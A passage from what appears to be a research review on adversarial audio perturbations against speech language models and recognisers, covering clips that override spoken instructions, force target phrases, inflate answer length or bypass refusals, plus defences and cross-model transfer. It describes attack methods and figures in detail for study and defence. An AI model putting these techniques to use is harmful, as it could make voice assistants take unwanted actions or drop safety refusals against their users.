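A further test suggests that the clip replaced only part of the instruction. When asked to identify the speaker's gender and reply in French, the model replied in English but still identified the gender correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% without the clip. A second clip, optimised towards human transcripts instead of the model's own, reduced accuracy to 55.6% because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering.

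A clip's effect can also depend on the speech that follows it. One clip made to silence Chinese speech silenced 92.6% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, though limiting its amplitude to 0.02 cut the Chinese figure to 63.7%. The clip comes before the speech and can't contain information about the speech's language, so the effect must come from combining the clip's vectors with the model's own representation of that language.

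Ziv and colleagues showed that a perturbation can be found without using the language model. They recorded a synthetic voice saying a target phrase and stored the encoder's output. Then they searched for one perturbation that would make the encoder produce nearly the same output when added to any recording. With these perturbations, Qwen2-Audio wrote exactly "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings on average, and "I will delete your data" for 91.5%. For "Hey Qwen" the figure was 72.8%, counting spellings such as "Quinn" as correct. Random noise of the same maximum amplitude never produced any of the phrases. The language model works normally in this attack, responding to roughly the vectors that the target phrase would have produced.

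The perturbation was probably audible. Its amplitude limit of 0.02 is about 655 levels in a 16-bit recording, and *WaveGuard* described 500 levels as fairly perceptible. Ziv and colleagues claimed it was imperceptible based on a spectrogram.

Much smaller changes can make an answer run on. Cheng and colleagues limited each sample to a change of 0.0001, or about three levels out of 32,768, and changed only the parts of a recording that contained speech. They made a separate perturbation for each recording, with the aim of keeping the probability of the end marker low. On two models that answer in speech, the average answer grew from about 200 tokens to more than 900:

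| Model | Average answer, original recording | Random noise | Optimised perturbation | Share reaching the limit of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio, 1.5 billion parameters | 198 | 206 | 942 | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat, 8 billion | 214 | 211 | 920 | 84% |

The words of the answers stayed largely the same, and most of the extra output was silence. Nobody knows how long the answers would have lasted without the limit.

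A simplified model shows why so little change is enough. If the end marker had the same chance of appearing at every step, an average answer length of 200 tokens would mean a chance of 1 in 200 per step. For 87% of answers to last 1,024 steps, that chance would have to fall to about 1 in 7,400, which takes a drop of about 3.6 in the marker's score before softmax. The perturbation doesn't have to produce any particular word. When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of their objective that suppresses the end marker, only 12% of answers reached the limit.

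### Whether safety training in text covers sound

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests in text, and add sound or images later. Researchers have found that a model that refuses harmful requests in writing and ordinary speech often fails to refuse them when the sound or image contains an optimised perturbation.

One possible reason is that the vectors a model computes from sound fall in a region that text training affected little. Refusal in language models depends partly on a direction in activation space that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tracked this direction in two models during further training on harmless data. In Audio Flamingo 3, whose projection compresses the sound, audio vectors lay far from the region where text training had set the boundary for refusal.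 Further training on audio weakened the refusal signal, but training on transcripts of the same data preserved it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and text vectors overlapped, and both kinds of training weakened the signal, with text training weakening it more.

Whether text training carries over therefore depends on the model's design. The Qwen2.5-Omni result also means that overlap doesn't make refusals more durable, because changes made through either kind of input then affect the same boundary. Models also differ in how they behave without perturbations. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to audio than to the same prompts in text, while Qwen2 did the opposite.

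*SARSteer* (2025) offers evidence that a model's text training can still help it refuse audio requests. The method uses a direction derived from text to shift the model's activations towards refusal while it processes audio, which cut failures under small perturbations from 24.4% to 6.0%. The perturbations were a weak test, however, because random noise caused slightly more failures (27.2%) than the optimised perturbations.

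### What happens inside the encoder

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) studied how perturbations change the vectors in two speech encoders, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, without a language model attached. For each frame of sound at each layer, they estimated *local intrinsic dimensionality* from the distances to the nearest other frames. If the frames around a point fill d dimensions evenly, doubling the distance takes in 2^d times as many neighbours. A high value means the vectors spread out in many directions, and clean speech usually gives lower values in later layers.

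Optimised perturbations raised the dimension most. At an SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation designed to distort WavLM's final layer raised the dimension by 6.7 and the word error rate by 47 percentage points. A second talker at the same relative volume raised the dimension by 1.5 and the error rate by 10 points. The perturbations differed most from ordinary noise in the early layers. These results fit the idea that perturbations push speech off the thin region that clean recordings occupy, but a larger rise in dimension did not always bring more errors. At 0 dB, a second talker raised the dimension by only 4.6 and the error rate by 100 points, while the perturbation raised the dimension by 16 and the error rate by 94 points.

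Two problems with the data limit the comparison. The Gaussian noise had a fixed strength, so at the two lowest ratios, 0 and 10 dB, it was much weaker than the perturbations it was compared with. The reported error increases for ordinary noise are also identical for the two encoders in all 15 conditions, which is hardly possible for two different networks and suggests a copying mistake.

Other work shows where models are sensitive but not why. *SoundBreak* (2026) perturbed only the audio given to models that also take video and text. Attacks on the first ten layers did the most damage among the groups of layers tested. The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their answers to clean inputs, so low confidence would be a poor warning sign. In *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026), dropping speech vectors in Qwen2-Audio's middle layers mainly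 made the model repeat itself, and merging them could make it write fluent but unrelated Chinese. These are large internal changes, and a faint sound may not cause anything similar.

### Defences and what they cost

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested defences on Qwen2-Audio and measured how much these reduced its performance on ordinary recordings. The defences included adding noise to the recording, denoising it, and *activation patching*. For activation patching, they found the neurons that perturbations change most, ran the model on a denoised copy of the recording, and copied those neurons' values into the run on the original recording.

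| Defence | Word error rate, clean read speech | Quality of answers about audio (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.28 |
| Random noise, weakest level | 7.25% | 5.96 |
| Random noise, strongest level | 27.88% | 5.25 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the encoder | 2.86% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 3.15% | 6.80 |

Patching reduces accuracy the least but triples the computation. Its protection is also less certain than the table suggests. When Djanibekov and colleagues measured protection, they copied activations from the true clean recording, which a deployed system would not have, and used the denoised copy only to measure the loss of accuracy. They also did not design the perturbations to defeat the patching.

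One failed defence added a constant of 1 to the output of the most sensitive 0.1% of the encoder's neurons, and this raised the word error rate from 2.64% to 85.93%. The language model tolerated interventions much better, which suggests that the encoder is the more fragile part.

A denoiser is usually a neural network itself. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that imperceptible perturbations can make such networks' output less intelligible than the noisy speech they were given. Random noise gave some protection, but only when it was loud enough to harm the denoisers' normal performance. Cheng and colleagues found that MP3 compression weakened their perturbations, but warned that an attacker who expected compression could allow for it.

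Detecting perturbed recordings would leave the sound unchanged. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the dimension at each of an encoder's 12 layers. It ranked a perturbed recording as more suspicious than an ordinary noisy one 78% to 100% of the time. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, a classifier set to catch 95% of perturbed recordings also flagged 11% to 69% of ordinary noisy ones. Few perturbations that faint caused transcription errors, but a speech language model can react to much fainter ones. Assuming a speech level of 0.05, Cheng and colleagues' perturbations would have an SNR of about 54 dB or more, which is outside the range the detector was tested on.

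### Explanations borrowed from images

The results on speech language models fit the argument that many tiny changes add up, but they are weak evidence for it. Ten seconds of sound contain 160,000 numbers that a perturbation can push in harmful directions, and random noise with the same amplitude limit as the adversarial perturbations had no effect in experiments by Ziv and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Huang and colleagues compared the change that an image network's gradient predicts with the change that actually occurs. A similar comparison for a speech language model would be straightforward, but no one appears to have published one.

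The evidence on geometry comes from text models without an encoder (Fort) and encoders without a language model (Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues), rather than from complete speech language models. Nobody appears to have run the relabelling experiment on any kind of sound, so the explanation based on predictive patterns that people don't use remains untested for these models. Ziv and colleagues suggest adversarial training for the encoder but did not try it.

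Superposition is a natural candidate explanation, but it is also untested. A language model's layers already represent many features learned from text, and audio input adds vectors that may overlap with those features in ways that text never does. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to count the features that perturbed photographs activate in ResNet-18. Repeating this count on a speech language model, using clean recordings and the same recordings with random noise or optimised perturbations of equal size, would show whether faint sounds work by activating many unrelated features at once.

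## When a perturbation made for one model fools another

Most of the experiments so far used the target model's gradients to compute each perturbation. A company can prevent this by keeping its model's weights private, but a perturbation made on a different model may still fool the company's model. Researchers can also use this transfer to test the explanations for adversarial examples, because each explanation gives a different reason why two models would share a weakness.

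To first order, an L2 perturbation that follows one model's input gradient raises a second model's loss by cos θ times as much as the best perturbation of the same size, where θ is the angle between the two models' input gradients. For ten seconds of audio with 160,000 samples, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√160,000, or 1/400. If the two gradients have a cosine of 0.1, the transferred perturbation has a tenth of the effect of the best one but 40 times the effect of random noise. Making it ten times larger, which lowers the SNR by 20 dB, would give it the same effect as the best perturbation of the original size. An untargeted perturbation can therefore transfer between models whose gradients are only slightly aligned. A targeted one requires more similarity, because the same change must lead both models to the chosen answer as well as away from the correct one.

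### Wrong labels and chosen labels

Szegedy and colleagues' result fits this arithmetic, since enlarging their perturbations made them fool a network trained on different digit images far more often. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested large networks trained on ImageNet. Untargeted perturbations transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never made a second network give the chosen label. Targeted perturbations succeeded far more often when the group made each one against several networks at once, which stops it from relying on the quirks of any single network.

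Targeted transfer is easier on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. In Nakkiran's tests, about half of ordinary PGD perturbations produced the chosen label in a new network. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested whether more specific targets transfer less well. Their target was a chosen order for the network's top k answers. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane might have to give "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. With k = 1, more than 30% of perturbations transferred. As k grew, the transfer rate fell to about 10%, which they treat as chance, although the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the network it was made for.

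### Recognisers trained alike

A chosen sentence is a far more specific target than a chosen label. In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing at most the random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and made 17,243 adversarial examples, each targeting one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". None made another copy output the chosen phrase or rank it among its ten most likely transcripts. The examples failed to transfer even between copies trained with the same seed, because small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors made those copies differ. Nearly 240,000 further examples, made with PGD, also failed to transfer.

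The group then made the task as easy as possible by targeting the transcript the recogniser ranked second most likely. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. For the third most likely transcript, the figures were 3.0% and 31%.

These tests counted only exact matches with the chosen text, so they do not show that the other copies transcribed the speech correctly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, also dispute the conclusion that targeted transfer is impossible. They report examples that transferred from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers, and attribute earlier failures to perturbations that contained only weak traces of the target phrase. However, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability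 of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, still describe poor transfer as the usual result for perturbations made on a single recogniser.

### How much the length of the answer matters

Some of the same researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up paper, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues' *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at zero whichever part they removed, so they built a recogniser with only about 250,000 parameters for the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies of it, and changed one thing at a time.

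| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted perturbations that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of a fixed frequency conversion | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

Transfer was almost perfect when the recogniser gave a single label, as an image classifier does. The drop for four digits is about what we would expect if each digit transferred independently, since four independent events with a 42% chance each all happen 3% of the time. If each word also had an independent 42% chance, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts.

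The length of the target phrase alone can't explain the DeepSpeech result, because "open the door" has only three words. If each word had had a one-in-nine chance of transferring, about three of the 2,253 examples with that target would have succeeded. Each word must therefore have been less likely to transfer between the larger recognisers than between the small ones. The small study also set no hard limit on the size of its perturbations, so its percentages probably overstate how well faint ones transfer.

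The researchers also tested images, and the transfer rate fell to 19%. They flattened each picture of a handwritten digit into one long row of numbers and passed it through a speech recogniser, including the frequency conversion. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, for which the same researchers measured a transfer rate of 100%.

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier and colleagues also tested an easier target for speech. They trained five small recognisers and made perturbations that only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these transferred, compared with none of the perturbations that targeted full phrases in the DeepSpeech tests.

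### Untargeted perturbations that fail to transfer

A perturbation can also fail to transfer even when its goal is easy. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* measured how much four denoising networks changed a standard speech intelligibility score. A perturbation made for a given network lowered the score by 0.49 to 1.25. On any of the other three networks, the same perturbation left a small improvement of 0.03 to 0.08, close to what the networks achieve on unperturbed speech.

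The researchers then tested transfer under more favourable conditions. They allowed louder perturbations, made them against two versions of the Demucs denoiser, and tested them on a third version. Speech quality fell slightly, but the speech stayed intelligible.

The perturbations' small size is a likely reason they failed to transfer. The main experiments kept them 12 dB below the estimated threshold of hearing, whereas an earlier study by Dong and colleagues found that audible perturbations do transfer between denoisers. A demanding target can't explain the failure, because the perturbations were untargeted.

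### What shared pretraining changes

Many recent recognisers start from *self-supervised pretraining*, in which a network learns from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Engineers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller set of transcribed speech. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compares transfer between such models with transfer between ordinary recognisers, all trained on the same audiobooks. The untargeted perturbations had an SNR of 25 dB. In the last column, 0% would mean that the second recogniser wrote the chosen sentence perfectly.

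| Perturbation made for | Tested on | What the two share besides data | Word error rate, untargeted | Word error rate against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | Recurrent encoder and decoder | Nothing | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent encoder | Transformer encoder and decoder | Nothing | 34.3% | 108% |
| Recurrent encoder | The same encoder with a decoder | Encoder weights | 121% | 85.8% |
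| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | Pretrained weights | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | Pretrained weights | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | Pretraining method | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | Pretraining method | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The difference between the two kinds of transfer is clearest in the third row. With an identical encoder, the untargeted perturbation ruined the transcript, but the targeted one barely brought it closer to the chosen sentence, because a different decoder processes the disturbed encoder output differently. The last row shows that transfer does not require shared weights, since the large wav2vec 2.0 model has a different size and started from different weights.

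Olivier and colleagues then made a stronger set of targeted perturbations, at an average SNR of 30 dB. They optimised each one against two pretrained recognisers together and used a third to decide when to stop. On 12 other recognisers, they counted the share of words that matched the chosen sentence:

| Recognisers tested | Words matching the chosen sentence | Words wrong compared with the real speech |
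|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two with self-supervised pretraining on other or additional recordings | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The perturbations were designed to produce particular sentences, and they therefore caused transcription errors in every recogniser, including those without pretraining. The intended words appeared mainly in recognisers trained on similar recordings in a similar way.

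Pretrained models are usually more accurate, which could have confounded the comparison, so the group trained wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch and compared them with pretrained ones of similar accuracy. A pretrained model with a word error rate of 11.1% matched about 43% of the target characters when the perturbation came from either of two larger pretrained models. A model trained from scratch with a word error rate of 11.3% matched 7% to 11%. This is good evidence that pretraining, and not just accuracy, affects how well a perturbation made for one model works on another.

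The way an attacker searches for a perturbation also affects whether it fools another model. Many networks use *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. When the group kept dropout on during the search, each step used a slightly different network. This made the search longer, but a perturbation found without dropout lost its effect on the second model.

They suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. Speech is so redundant that a person can follow it with most of its frequencies removed, so two recognisers can transcribe it equally well using different clues. A network that has to predict the hidden sound itself needs more of those clues, so two such networks should share more of them. They did not measure this overlap directly.

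### Fine-tuned copies of a public model

Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection this gives. They fine-tuned two versions of Whisper and two other large recognisers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then used only the public models to make untargeted perturbations at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The perturbations raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The public models' average was higher, at about 136% over the same 12 combinations of model and language, so fine-tuning removed only part of the weakness.

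Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 lowered the word error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

The errors depended on how the recogniser generates text. Whisper sometimes produced fluent but unrelated sentences. For a Portuguese recording about a late train, it output a subtitle credit and a line thanking the audience for watching. The CTC recognisers mostly broke words into malformed pieces.

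The proposed defence, also called TransferBreaker, is a form of adversarial training that starts from the attacker's likely position. It differs from the ordinary kind in three ways:

- For about half of the training steps, it uses perturbations made against the frozen public model, since an outsider would have access to that model.
- For the rest, it combines the gradients of the public and private models. The search begins with the public model's gradient and gives the private model's more weight at each step, until both count equally.
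- It adds a penalty whenever the private model's encoder output for a perturbed recording differs from the public model's output for the clean one.

Averaged over all three languages, this lowered the word error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. For Polish and Portuguese on three of the recognisers, Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker applies the same procedure to the public model, using other recordings, and makes perturbations against the resulting copy. The following averages are for these two languages and three recognisers.

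| How the private model was trained | Clean speech | Perturbations from the public model | Perturbations from the attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Only perturbations from the public model | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on the public model's perturbations gave the best protection against them but the worst against perturbations made with the attacker's copy, leaving other weaknesses in place. The full method narrows that gap, but it beats ordinary adversarial training by only two points against the informed attacker. An attacker with direct access to the private model's weights could still cause word error rates of 54.5% to 61.0%, about the same as with ordinary adversarial training. Training with the full method also takes about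 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the group did not test targeted perturbations.

To measure how much two fine-tuned models share, the group also trained a copy with the same public model, defence and recordings, changing only the random seed. Perturbations made for that copy caused word error rates of 45% to 53% on the original, about eight or nine percentage points lower than perturbations made with direct access to it. In the DeepSpeech tests, perturbations made for an equally careful copy did not transfer, but those models started from random weights and the perturbations had to produce an exact phrase. These results don't show how much each difference contributed.

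### Models that combine images or sound with language

Results for vision-language models, which take images and text, seem at first to contradict those for image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make such models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The images worked on the models they were optimised against, including several at once, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model. Partial transfer appeared only between models that were almost copies, such as two saved stages of a single training run, or models with the same starting point and slightly different training data. Optimising images against a larger group of very similar models improved this transfer.

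These perturbations were designed to produce a type of answer, so they are closer to targeted attacks than to untargeted ones. They also had to work through the encoder, the projection and the language model together. Matching one part was not enough for them to transfer, as with the recogniser that shared an encoder but not a decoder.

Ziv and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio imitates a spoken phrase at the encoder's output, which suggests that such attacks could transfer between speech language models that share only an encoder. Another model with the same encoder should receive the same imitation, and its developers will have trained it to understand speech in that form. Transfer should be weaker if they have trained the encoder further. A clip optimised through the whole model to produce a particular behaviour, like Ma and colleagues' silencing clips, could easily behave like Schaeffer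 and colleagues' images instead. An experiment with several models built on one encoder could test both predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

If perturbations exploit predictive patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, separately trained models should share weaknesses whenever they learn from similar data. Untargeted transfer fits this well, appearing between digit classifiers trained on different images, between ImageNet networks, and between speech recognisers with and without pretraining. Its failure between denoisers does not rule out this explanation, because two models can use some of the same patterns without sharing enough of them for a very faint perturbation to work.

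The DeepSpeech results are harder to explain. Targeted perturbations did not transfer between models trained on identical data, so shared data can't guarantee that two models use the same patterns. Olivier and colleagues explain this by adding that speech contains more usable clues than any one recogniser needs, and that two models must agree on many of them for a perturbation to produce the same whole sentence in both. Their account also explains why the ordered lists of answers failed to transfer between image classifiers.

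If adversarial examples come from interference between features, two models should instead share a weakness when their feature directions overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks did so when the data forced them into one arrangement. Shared pretraining could also give speech models similar overlaps, but the transfer results fit equally well if the models learned the same features and arranged them differently. It would help to measure the angles between matching features in two recognisers and check whether these predict transfer better than the features themselves do.

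Shared weights give the strongest reason to expect a perturbation to transfer, and perturbations do transfer among Whisper models fine-tuned from the same starting model, among wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned the same way, and between near-copies of vision-language models. But shared weights can't explain transfer in general, because perturbations also transfer between networks that have no weights in common.

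Results for both images and speech best fit the prediction that transfer depends on how many features two models share, relative to how many the attacker's goal requires. Shared weights and similar pretraining increase the overlap. With a larger perturbation budget, a small overlap is enough for an untargeted attack, while a long or precise target requires more overlap. On this view, speech recognisers resist targeted transfer mainly because they output sentences, and less because their input is sound. The single-label experiment, in which transfer between small recognisers rose to 99%, supports this directly, though only for models far smaller than those in use.
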